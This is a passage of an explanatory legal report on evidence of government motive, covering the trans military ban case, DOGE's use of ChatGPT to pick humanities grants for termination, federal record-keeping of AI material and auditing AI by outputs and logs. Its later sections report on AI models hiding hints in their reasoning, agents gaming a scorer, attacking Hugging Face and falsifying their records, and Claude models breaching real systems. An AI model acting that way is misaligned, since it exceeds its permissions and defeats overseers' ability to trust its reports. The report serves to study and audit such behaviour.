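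The drawback is that lawyers usually help write the answers, and nobody can ask an immediate follow-up question. An official who answers vaguely faces few consequences unless the judge is willing to order a deposition.

Reyes tried to get around this at a hearing on October 14, 2026. She let the plaintiffs put ten written questions to Hegseth, with answers due by November 5, and warned that she would order a deposition if he was vague or evasive, according to Assigned Media's *TWIBS* (2026). She acknowledged the demands on his time but said "he has time to tweet". Her main reason, according to Law360's *Hegseth Trans Slur May Lead To Deposition, Judge Says*, was that his recent use of a slur for transgender people could show animus behind the policy.

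The government had asked Reyes to rule without a trial and objected to her considering Hegseth's posts at all, as The Advocate's *Trump administration tells federal judge to ignore Pete Hegseth’s anti-trans posts* (2026) reports. The objection is stronger against a slur from long after the policy was issued than against Hegseth's post about the policy when he issued it, which is the kind of contemporary statement Powell had in mind. The later slur is weaker evidence of what moved him in February 2025, but it still has some bearing on whether he was hostile.

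Hegseth answered under oath and stood by his descriptions of transgender people. The Justice Department then asked Reyes to exclude his words from the trial, according to Out's *Pete Hegseth defended his anti-trans slurs under penalty of perjury* (2026).

On November 16, according to The Advocate's *'You're doing it'* (2026), Reyes gave the government 28 days to hand over records it had withheld under the deliberative process privilege and to arrange answers to questions its lawyers had blocked in depositions. She also allowed the plaintiffs to question Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army. She reasoned that the government's motives were central to the case. Her reasoning follows the D.C. Circuit's 1998 ruling that the government cannot use this privilege in a lawsuit directed at its own intent. The order gives the plaintiffs access to what officials wrote to one another before they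 had a lawsuit to defend, which Hegseth's answers could not provide.

The deadline is December 14, and Reyes has scheduled the trial for January. Federal News Network's *Trans military ban lawsuit expands to thousands of troops* (2026) reported on December 3 that the case now covers thousands of troops. The Supreme Court docket for *United States v. Talbott* (2026) shows that the government asked the justices on August 27 to review the June decision. The justices were due to consider the request on December 4. If they take the case and adopt Walker's test, much of the evidence about hostility that Reyes has ordered will no longer matter.

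## When officials decide with AI: what belongs in the record

The messages and drafts that reveal an official's reasons now sometimes include the official's prompts to an AI system and its responses. In a lawsuit over canceled humanities grants, the government left such material out of the record it first gave the court.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, funds books, research, archives and museum projects. Outside experts normally review each application, a council of private citizens makes a recommendation, and the chairperson decides. In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that had passed through this process. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the agency for about twenty years, could remember only a couple of earlier terminations, and in those the recipients had broken the terms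 of the grant.

Judge Colleen McMahon (not the Secretary McMahon of the Education Department case) reconstructed what happened in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to DEI and related subjects.

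On March 12 Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created that January, met the agency's leaders. Neither man had experience in government or in awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then looked for more grants to end among those the staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt told it to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. Two of the answers show the range:

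- A documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, was DEI because it explored an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights".
- A project to digitize radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra from 1958 to 1979 was DEI because it shared "valuable cultural heritage".

Fox copied the answers, under the heading "DEI Rationale", into the spreadsheets he used to choose grants for termination. He sent the results to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, without telling him where the explanations came from. McDonald replied on April 1 that there was no justification for ending a grant if its explanation showed no DEI component. But he added, "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice and spared only about 40 of the grants from the Biden years.

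DOGE wrote the termination notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. The April 1 version did not mention DEI. It told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the agency was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". A recipient with only this letter could not have known that a chatbot had helped select the grant.

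### Opening the record

Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several scholars sued in May 2025. McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations in July, before anyone outside the government knew about ChatGPT's part in them. The government then filed a very small administrative record for the 1,400 decisions. McMahon counted 27 documents in it, while the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* gives the number as 23.

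The government argued that the case had to be decided on that file. In September McMahon disagreed, saying the challengers could seek evidence from outside the record because their lawsuit was mainly about the First Amendment, according to Law & Crime's *'Not optional or negotiable'* (2025). This is close to Currey's view that the legal test for a claim determines what evidence is relevant. The government continued to object.

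In December she ruled on the record. An agency must supply everything its decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly, but this file contained only NEH's papers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it lacked a spreadsheet that the agencies had edited together and several email attachments that the final approvals depended on. The file also did not explain how anyone had chosen the grants.

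McMahon (2025), in *Order*, found that the record was "far from complete" and that the government had not made "a good faith review of the files". The second finding was about the government's search for documents. It was not a finding that officials had made the decision in bad faith, which is the kind of bad faith *Overton Park* requires. She did not need to find that, because the record was incomplete and the constitutional claims allowed discovery in any case. She told the government to search the files of every agency and person involved by January 16, 2026, and to make Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson available for depositions by January 30.

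Like Judge Joun, McMahon ordered documents and depositions together instead of completing the record first. Her order was safer than his because the First Amendment claims gave her a reason to order depositions regardless of the state of the record.

The government produced about 3,700 documents on January 16 and withheld or blacked out others. After negotiations, 96 documents remained in dispute, and McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order*, rejected every claim of privilege over them. The government had argued that emails among officials at the different agencies were legally privileged, even when no lawyer took part, because everyone shared the aim of ending the grants lawfully. McMahon answered that this theory would make nearly all routine coordination between agencies secret.

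Another judge had already treated AI use as something that can belong in an administrative record. Six months before McMahon's ruling, *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record* (Young, 2025) granted a request to complete the record on "AI Use" in a separate dispute over federal grants. Young gave no reasons, so the order is a weak precedent.

### What each kind of evidence revealed

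| Evidence | What it revealed | What it left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The original record | That NEH staff had reviewed grants and that terminations followed | How anyone chose the grants, and with what tools |
| The spreadsheets | The search terms, the prompt, and ChatGPT's answer for each grant | Whether anyone checked the answers, and who had the last word |
| The emails | That McDonald objected and treated the decision as DOGE's | Whether claims made in the emails were true |
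| The depositions | What Fox and Cavanaugh read, what they told others, and how they used the answers | Whether witnesses were describing their own roles accurately |

The spreadsheets were probably the most useful evidence, because they allowed comparisons. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, which the government then canceled. It answered "No" for a program in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read literature about war, because that project "focuses on veterans". A judge who saw only one of these answers might have thought it odd, but could not have seen that ChatGPT gave different answers for two projects about veterans.

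The emails showed that DOGE was in charge. Some carry the numbering of the agency's administrative record, so the first file may have contained hints of DOGE's role, although they were hard to interpret without the attachments. In another message, an NEH official told a grant recipient that DOGE had canceled the award and that the staff "didn't realize it was happening".

An email from the time can still mislead. On March 31 Fox wrote to McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top on this". Cavanaugh testified that they had received no such pressure and that the line was a tactic to speed things up. Without his deposition, the court might have taken the email as evidence that the White House was pushing for the terminations.

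The depositions also established that Fox had never defined DEI for ChatGPT, did not know how it interpreted the term, and had done nothing to stop it from discriminating by race. He and Cavanaugh had read the short descriptions but none of the applications. McDonald said he had not known that Fox used ChatGPT and did not think AI was an appropriate way to choose which grants to end. When lawyers showed him some of the explanations, he agreed that they made no sense.

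But McDonald also testified that he had been "the final decider". His own email contradicted this, and McMahon believed the email. The two examples suggest that courts learn most when they can check testimony and documents against each other, which is hard to do if the mental-processes bar excludes the testimony and the record omits the documents.

### The judgment of May 2026

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for the challengers on three grounds. DOGE had no authority to end the grants, because Congress had given grant decisions to the chairperson. The government had violated the First Amendment by ending grants because they seemed to express a DEI viewpoint, or because the Biden administration had awarded them. It had also violated equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected traits to choose which grants to end.

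The judge did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court suggest that claims under the Act about canceled grants may belong in a different court, and the Authors Guild's side acknowledged that those orders seemed to rule out its claims for now. The Act's "whole record" requirement helped bring out the evidence, but the judgment rests on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority.

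The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". Officials had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could identify a grant that Fox had kept after reviewing ChatGPT's explanation and disagreeing with it. McMahon's view seems clearly right. If the land agency's permit officer gave every application to a ranger and signed whatever the ranger sent back, the agency could not blame the ranger for the refusals.

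The equal protection ruling may be easier to attack. McMahon held that the officials had openly classified by race and other traits, so the challengers did not have to prove a hidden motive under *Arlington Heights*. But the search terms and explanations mostly described the projects' subjects, not the people who received the grants, so a white historian could have lost a grant for a book about a Black judge. The government denied that it had classified anyone by a protected trait, and an appeals court may take that argument more seriously than McMahon did. The finding that DOGE lacked authority does not depend on the equal protection ruling.

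McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations and ordered it to rescind them. The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and neighboring states, on July 6. On August 5 McMahon ordered the government to hold back 2.5 percent of the grant money in case the challengers' lawyers are later entitled to a share. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing on August 27, 2026.

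### Whether ChatGPT was pleasing its user

McMahon also speculated about why ChatGPT's explanations were so poor. She thought it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to label grants as DEI, and had supplied such reasons to satisfy them. AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

Many of the explanations support her. ChatGPT classified a new edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome as DEI, with the explanation that it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also classified a medical humanities program at Georgetown University as DEI, on the grounds that the program would improve the well-being of students preparing for medical careers. These look like excuses for an answer already given, and in a sense they were, because the prompt required "Yes" or "No" first and a language model writes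 its text in order. Unless the model reasoned before it replied, the explanation could not have helped produce the answer.

The many "Yes" answers have a simpler explanation, though. Fox asked whether each project related "at all" to DEI and did not define the term. Most humanities projects concern some group of people or some culture, so a very literal reading of the question would produce many "Yes" answers whoever asked it. ChatGPT also did not agree every time, since it answered "No" for the West Texas program.

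McMahon's theory also depends on how Fox sent the requests. In one long conversation, earlier questions can influence later answers. If he sent each description in a new session, ChatGPT would normally have had no repeated requests to infer anything from. In her account of the prompt, McMahon does not specify which he did.

An experiment could have tested these possibilities. An expert would take perhaps 200 of the descriptions, use the same version of ChatGPT, and send each description in a new session under several conditions:

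1. Fox's original prompt, repeated a few times to see how much the answers vary by chance
2. The same prompt with a sentence saying that the user hopes to keep the grants
3. The same prompt with a sentence saying that the user hopes to end them
4. A prompt that defines DEI and allows the answer "not enough information"

The expert would also run the original prompt through all 200 descriptions in one conversation. Suppose separate sessions produced 150 "Yes" answers. If the number fell to 90 when the user hoped to keep the grants and rose to 180 when the user hoped to end them, ChatGPT's answers would depend on what the user seemed to want. If it stayed near 150 in both cases but fell to 60 when the prompt included a definition, the vague question would be the main problem. A jump only in the long conversation would fit McMahon's theory best, but the expert would need to shuffle the descriptions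 to check that a few early ones had not caused it.

A similar test would help with the two veterans' projects, which differed in more than the people they served. The expert could swap "Chinese American" and "West Texas" in the two descriptions and change nothing else. If the "Yes" then went to the description that now said "Chinese American", that would be much better evidence of what caused it than the original pair.

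None of this would have changed the result, because the officials were responsible for the answers they adopted, whatever had produced them. It would matter more in a case where officials said they had asked a neutral question and trusted the reply.

### When AI material is a federal record

Running such an experiment properly requires the prompt, the descriptions and a note of which model answered, so someone must have kept them. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve certain documents. On August 21, 2026, the National Archives sent agencies guidance on how the Act applies to AI, with a covering note from Fischer (2026), *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers*. Under the Act, a "federal record" is information that an agency must keep, even if it never becomes part of an administrative record.

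According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI material becomes a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, such as whether officials rely on it for a decision, share it or put it into an agency system. Using an AI system does not create a record by itself. The guidance also covers logs, which it calls "audit trails".

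| Material | Probably a federal record | Probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system and either shared or used for official purposes | Kept only for an employee's own convenience |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Research results that nobody acts on |
| Logs | Captured by the agency and used, for example, in an investigation | Left in the AI system and never used |
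| Software | Written by or for the agency, or heavily modified by it | Ordinary commercial products such as ChatGPT |

Fox's spreadsheets would almost certainly qualify, since he shared and relied on them. The history in his ChatGPT account is less certain to qualify. Under the guidance, an agency has not necessarily "received" information on an outside company's platform unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it for official use.

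Agencies do not have to keep every federal record for long. They may destroy a "transitory" record, one needed for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial obligations, as soon as they no longer need it. They may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, once the later one exists. An official might argue that a working spreadsheet containing the prompt was only an intermediary step toward the final list of grants to cancel. If the agency then deleted the spreadsheet, the list would still include ChatGPT's answers but perhaps not the prompt.

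The rule makes sense for ordinary drafts, because few people want the government to store every version of every letter. But it suits AI prompts badly, because the wording of a prompt can largely determine the output, and a later reader usually can't recover that wording from the output alone.

In the canoe permit example, the search log may not count as a federal record if nobody at the land agency looks at it before refusing the permit, because the agency has not used it for anything. Yet the log would be the best evidence that the model never retrieved the newest boat count. The agency could close this gap by deciding in advance to save the logs of every permit decision, which the guidance allows.

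### A duty to keep and a duty to disclose

The guidance explicitly sets no policy on e-discovery, the exchange of electronic evidence in lawsuits. An agency can therefore follow the guidance carefully and still violate a court's order. It can also keep a document for decades without any challenger seeing it.

For example, the land agency may have to preserve the junior ranger's memo as a federal record, but can usually withhold it from the outfitter as privileged advice. The reverse can also happen if the permit officer reads a chatbot's summary of the riverbank survey on his screen, relies on it, and closes the window without saving it. A court could well treat the summary as part of what was before the agency when it decided. The officer's reliance also counts toward making the summary a federal record, but the agency no longer has a copy to file.

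An agency's third duty is to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence once it is in a lawsuit or should expect one. This duty can be hard to enforce. The scholarly associations asked McMahon to penalize the government over lost messages that McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had exchanged on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. She assumed for the sake of argument that the officials should have kept the messages, but refused because the associations had not shown that the loss harmed their case or that the officials had meant to deprive them of evidence.

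A challenger will find it difficult to show that a missing message would have helped when nobody can read it. The associations had thousands of other documents and won without the messages, so the loss probably did them little harm. A challenger whose whole case depended on one deleted prompt would be much worse off. Rules about keeping AI material therefore matter most before any lawsuit starts, when no judge can order a search.

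### What agencies should disclose

Some people want agencies to disclose their use of AI routinely. Ascher has listed questions for agencies to answer, and Ascher and Lewis have proposed minimum standards. Another proposal is a Model and System Dossier, which, as its name suggests, would document the model and the system built around it. Documenting both makes sense because no one can understand ChatGPT's part in the humanities decision without Fox's prompt and spreadsheets.

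The facts of that case suggest what a useful disclosure would have to contain:

- **The tool and its task.** The acting chairman himself did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations he was reading.
- **The version and settings.** Without them, nobody can repeat the queries and expect comparable answers.
- **The exact prompt, with any definitions.** The words "at all" may have added hundreds of grants to the list.
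- **The material the model received.** It saw brief descriptions, while the experts who had approved the grants saw full applications.
- **All the outputs, including those that officials ignored.** The "No" for the West Texas program was revealing only beside the "Yes" for the Chinese American veterans.
- **What people did with the outputs.** A count of how often officials overruled the model would show whether their review was real.

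How much an agency has to record about its use of AI should depend on whether the output could have affected the decision. Many employees use AI to correct their grammar, and an agency could reasonably object to documenting that in full. If the permit officer decided to refuse the outfitter and then asked a chatbot to shorten the letter, a line saying so would be enough. If the model recommended the refusal, the court needs the full documentation.

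Agencies may also claim that prompts are privileged because an official who tries out questions on a chatbot is thinking a decision through. This argument has some force when the official is only exploring. It is weaker when an official applies one fixed prompt to more than a thousand grants, because the prompt then works as the standard for the decision. The usual concern that people will give less candid advice if a judge might read it does not apply to a chatbot, though the official who writes the prompt might be less candid.

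### Options the software never offers

Even complete disclosure can leave out possibilities, because software influences which ones people write down. The Social Security Administration's electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) guides disability examiners through the steps of deciding a claim and produces a written explanation of the result. Software of this kind helps by reminding examiners of steps they might skip and giving reviewers explanations in a consistent form.

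The worry is that an examiner who has to use the program may think a claim deserves a result or a line of reasoning it does not offer, and choose the nearest available option. The file will then contain a complete and orderly explanation with no sign that she considered anything else. A court that reads the file will see what the program allowed her to record, and she may be the only person who knows what is missing. Completing the record would not help, because the missing alternative was never written down.

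Fox's prompt had the same effect on a smaller scale. NEH staff could rate a grant high, medium, low or not applicable, but ChatGPT had to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". It could not reply that a project had a slight connection to DEI, or that the description was too short to judge. McDonald's disagreement survived because he put it in an email, outside the spreadsheet.

An agency can reduce the problem by giving examiners a free-text box and a way to depart from the program's choices, and by counting how often they use either. It could also include the program's menus and instructions in the administrative record, so a judge can see which answers were possible. In the canoe case, the judge would want to know whether the system could have recommended a smaller permit or its instructions allowed it only to grant or refuse.

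## The case for auditing AI by its outputs and logs

To find out whether the permit system can recommend a smaller permit, an auditor can give it two hundred applications for which a cap of three trips a week is the obvious answer and count how often it recommends that cap. This test, called an output audit, does not require studying the system's menus and instructions, and there is a good case that output audits are usually enough.

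### Judging a system by what it does

The outfitter lost a season's income because the system refused the permit. The model's weights harmed no one until they led to a refusal, and if a model with alarming weights treated every applicant fairly, nobody would have much to complain about. Parts of American discrimination law also focus on effects, prohibiting practices that disadvantage one group more than others without a good enough justification, whatever anyone intended.

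Outputs are also the evidence that outsiders are most likely to get. Companies have become more secretive about their models and data as they compete, as Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out, but researchers and ordinary users can still test the systems they have access to. The best-known example is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica reported that the software wrongly rated Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups. Both claims can be true at once, as these invented figures show:

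| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later reoffended | 400 | 300 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Share of those rated high risk who reoffended | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Share of those who did not reoffend but had a high-risk rating | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, yet a law-abiding member of Group A is more than twice as likely to get one. Legislatures and courts have to decide which row of the table matters, since reading the software's code would not settle it. Once they have decided, an auditor can check compliance from the outputs.

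An auditor can also rerun an AI system on altered inputs, which nobody can do with an official. If a judge asked the permit officer whether he would have granted the permit to a white outfitter, the officer could only guess, and he would have good reason to guess in his own favor. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) made an early legal argument from this difference in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. An investigator can change one feature of an applicant and see whether a screening algorithm's decision changes. This doesn't require understanding the code, and Kleinberg and colleagues doubted that reading it would help much: "To know what an algorithm will do, one must run it."

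Their optimism depended on the law requiring organizations to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data. They warned that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. They also wanted investigators to examine what the designers had told the algorithm to predict, such as a salesperson's future revenue. So they were defending audits that combine outputs with good records of how people built the system, and an outsider who has only the outputs has less evidence.

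### One thousand applications, run twice

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 old permit applications and runs each through an AI system twice, once describing the applicant as white and once as Black, with nothing else changed. The system makes the same decision in 940 cases. In 50 of the other 60, it grants the permit to the white applicant and refuses the Black one, and in 10 it does the reverse.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some flips would happen even if race made no difference. But those flips should go each way about equally often, like coin tosses. The chance that 60 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 50 to 10 is about one in six million.

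The auditor should also measure the randomness by running every application twice without changing it. If 20 of these unchanged applications flip, ten in each direction, chance probably explains the ten odd cases in the main test and about ten of the 50. Race would account for the remaining 40, or four lost permits in every hundred applications. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of how models respond to hints, used far more repeats. For two of its three models, it ran each question 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each of three hints.

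The test proves that the system used race, whatever reasons it gave. The refusal letters may all cite crowding, and the river may really be crowded, but it was equally crowded in both versions of each application. Under *Arlington Heights*, the government can save a decision by proving it would have made the same one without the improper motive. A judge has to reconstruct what an official would have done, but here the agency can point to the second run, which came out the same for 940 applicants.

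It would have more trouble with the other 60, but a single flip is weak evidence about any one person because it could be chance. The auditor could run the outfitter's own application a hundred times as a white man's and a hundred times as a Black man's. If the system refused it 12 times as a white man's and 81 times as a Black man's, that would be strong evidence about his case.

The test does not show how race came to matter. The vendor may have trained the model on the agency's old decisions, or someone at the agency may have written an instruction that produced the effect. A court hearing a constitutional claim would want to know which, because the claim depends on what officials intended.

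A clean result would also prove less than a bad one. Suppose most Black outfitters in the region live in one county and the system gives applications from that county lower scores. Both versions of each application have the same address, so the decision would not change and the test would miss the problem. The auditor could vary the address too, but would have to think of doing so. Real applications seldom state the applicant's race, so a realistic test would change the surname, which may also suggest age or religion. The results apply only to the version of the system that the auditor tested.

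### What a log needs to contain

A paired test measures what a system tends to do, but an auditor needs the log to find out what happened on the day it refused the outfitter. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish this kind of review from explaining how a model works. An independent reviewer can check a system against a standard even if nobody can explain its internals, as long as the documents, data and logs exist. The European Union's AI Act includes duties to keep technical documentation and logs for this purpose, but Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as slow and optional.

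Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tried to measure how much a better record helps. Chernov, an independent researcher in Toronto, built a prototype that compares several possible actions, applies an organization's rules to each, picks one and saves a full record of the decision. He compared this record with the log of an admission controller, a common type of program that accepts or rejects one proposed action at a time. He then asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone:

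| Question | Full decision record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system approve the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each option that it rejected? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an option available that complied with the rules? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor work out the decision again and check it? | Yes | No |

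The six-to-two score is less impressive than it looks, because Chernov wrote the questions and tested his own prototype on only ten decisions. An admission controller also never receives the alternatives, so it was bound to fail most of the questions about them. Still, the comparison is useful for designing logs. If the permit system's log contains only "refused: over capacity", an auditor cannot tell whether the system evaluated a smaller permit. A record like Chernov's would list the three-trip permit and the rule that eliminated it.

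Chernov also worked out all ten decisions again from the records. This checks only the last step, whether the program chose the highest-ranked option that the rules allowed. A record would still pass if the program had ranked the options badly. The prototype also left out some information that his design called for, including the conditions at the time of the decision. Anyone trying to rerun a decision would need that information, though answering his six questions did not require it.

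Rerunning a language model's decision requires the prompt, version and settings, plus a copy of anything else that may have changed since. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that this includes the documents the system searches. If the land agency adds a new boat count on Tuesday, an auditor who reruns Monday's application will get Tuesday's search results unless somebody saved the old collection. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also recommend storing digital fingerprints of important files so that a later reader can detect changes. The system should not be able to edit its own log, as events in 2026 showed.

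The reason that Chernov's prototype records for a decision is the rule it actually applied. This is an advantage over a language model, whose written reasoning is more generated text and may leave out what caused the answer.

### Whether written reasoning admits its causes

Researchers measure the faithfulness of written reasoning by planting a hint and looking for an admission. A typical experiment works like this:

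1. Choose a question that the model answers correctly on its own.
2. Add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line above the question that gives the answer as B.
3. Ask again. If the model now answers B, the hint probably caused the change.
4. Read the written reasoning to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

The score in *CRoS* (2026) is the share of changed answers whose reasoning includes an admission that the hint had an influence. If 80 answers change and 20 of them include such an admission, the score is 25 percent. Deciding what counts as an admission takes some judgment. Under the grading instructions in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), a remark that an answer "seems to be the expected answer" counts, but a full derivation that happens to end at the hinted answer does not count if it gives no sign that anyone suggested that answer.

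Two studies from 2025 were discouraging for anyone who hoped to audit models by reading their reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models' reasoning often omitted hints the models had used, and Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning even on naturally worded questions. But Scott Emmons and colleagues then found that when a model could follow a hint only by doing a calculation too hard to complete without writing it down, the calculation usually appeared in the reasoning. They tested only Google's Gemini models.

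In October 2026, Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the Emmons experiment on eleven models from six families (*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*). Each model got 60 graduate-level science questions that it had already answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. A simple hint stated a wrong answer, while a complex hint required some arithmetic to find it.

With simple hints, every model followed the hint without disclosing it more often than it would have picked the same wrong answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints but nearly always said so.

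An auditor can therefore trust written reasoning more when the influence on a decision was complicated. But prejudice is simple, since a model can react to a surname without doing any arithmetic, so the written reasoning may be least reliable about the kind of influence a discrimination auditor is looking for.

A further experiment with five types of complex hint was more encouraging. Models often wrote out their working even when they could have managed without it, and silent following never exceeded 30 percent for any combination of model and hint type. But nobody had told the models to hide anything, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that this openness might disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads their reasoning. They also could not tell whether models that ignored complex hints had failed to work them out or were less inclined to use them.

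They also examined OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes versions from several stages of training. After an early stage, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the planted one, and wrote that it would give the planted one anyway. After the next stage, it followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it more often built an argument that ended at the planted answer and presented the result as its own. It concealed 57 percent of the hints it followed, up from 43 percent. This resembles an official who decides first and then asks the staff for a supporting memo, though the finding comes from a single family of models.

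These experiments weaken written reasoning as evidence, but they support the overall case for output audits. The researchers caught the omissions by changing an input and comparing outputs, without looking at any activations.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted

Investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had a much harder problem, because they had to infer the motives of hundreds of AI agents from what the agents had written and done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, is based on a six-day visit to OpenAI's offices. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on a message board they were not supposed to have.

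OpenAI had given the agents security exercises, some of which were impossible. Many agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. METR had an AI model classify the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. By this classification, 97 wanted information about the program that scored the exercises, or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. Understanding the scoring program seemed to be the main reason for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent.

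The percentages are uncertain because METR had no time to check the classifications carefully and thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. It also did the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators.

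In at least 96 transcripts, agents had also falsified the record of what they had done. METR found only small and obvious trials of this, but skillful falsification would have been harder to find. Most of the transcripts were also missing a little activity.

The broader conclusion, that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, looks much firmer. The agents had spent days on shared projects to fool the scorer before the attack, so their actions and messages agree with their stated reasons. They also seemed to assume that the scorer would check their actions but not their reasoning. They worked hard to alter the record of their actions and showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, which makes the reasoning somewhat more believable.

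METR could not test its conclusions by experiment because OpenAI had deactivated the main model. In an experiment, METR might have told some agents that Hugging Face held nothing about the scorer and counted how many still joined. Without one, it had plenty of evidence about what the agents said they wanted but less about what would have changed their behavior.

### What Claude believed

Anthropic could run such experiments when it investigated its own models. During security exercises, four Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it.

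In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In their written reasoning, the models regularly called the internet simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was Claude's own statements.

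The company had meanwhile examined three of the four incidents in depth and was most worried about Claude Mythos 5. Investigators first took the responses that model had received from the systems it contacted and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 percent of the responses probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly showed that it recognized such evidence in about 1 percent of cases.

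They then replayed the run from a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. If the model had acted only because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often.

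The belief did have some effect, however. When investigators inserted a plain statement that the system was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every replay, though in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model's answers also depended on who might read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers normally, and in 27 percent when investigators described the question as a private note.

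Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, but had "some reason to question" whether the stated belief was entirely genuine. Evidence from activations weakly supported that doubt. The replays make it fairly clear that the stated belief does not fully explain what the model did, but they don't establish what the model actually believed.

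Investigators also used replays to check a more reassuring log, in which an internal research model had broken into outside systems, then recognized the name of a real company and stopped. When they replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Anyone who read only the original transcript would probably have missed this and concluded that the model backs off once it knows a target is real.

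The edited transcripts in these experiments can't perfectly reproduce the original situation, and small changes in a question's wording changed the answers. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, although it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic still ranks written reasoning and answers to questions as its most trusted evidence, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a little surprising, since the mistake in July came from trusting written reasoning too much.

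### When the test or the log misleads

Every test relies on the assumption that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI system might also behave differently if it detects a test, even if nobody designed it to. Two thousand permit applications that match in pairs except for one line would be easy to recognize as a test.

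An auditor can make a test less obvious by using real applications and spreading them over several weeks. The auditor can also compare the results with the logs. If the system refused 40 percent of real applicants but refuses only 22 percent of the same applications in the test, something is wrong. Matching figures are reassuring, but they do not rule out different behavior in rare cases the auditor did not try.

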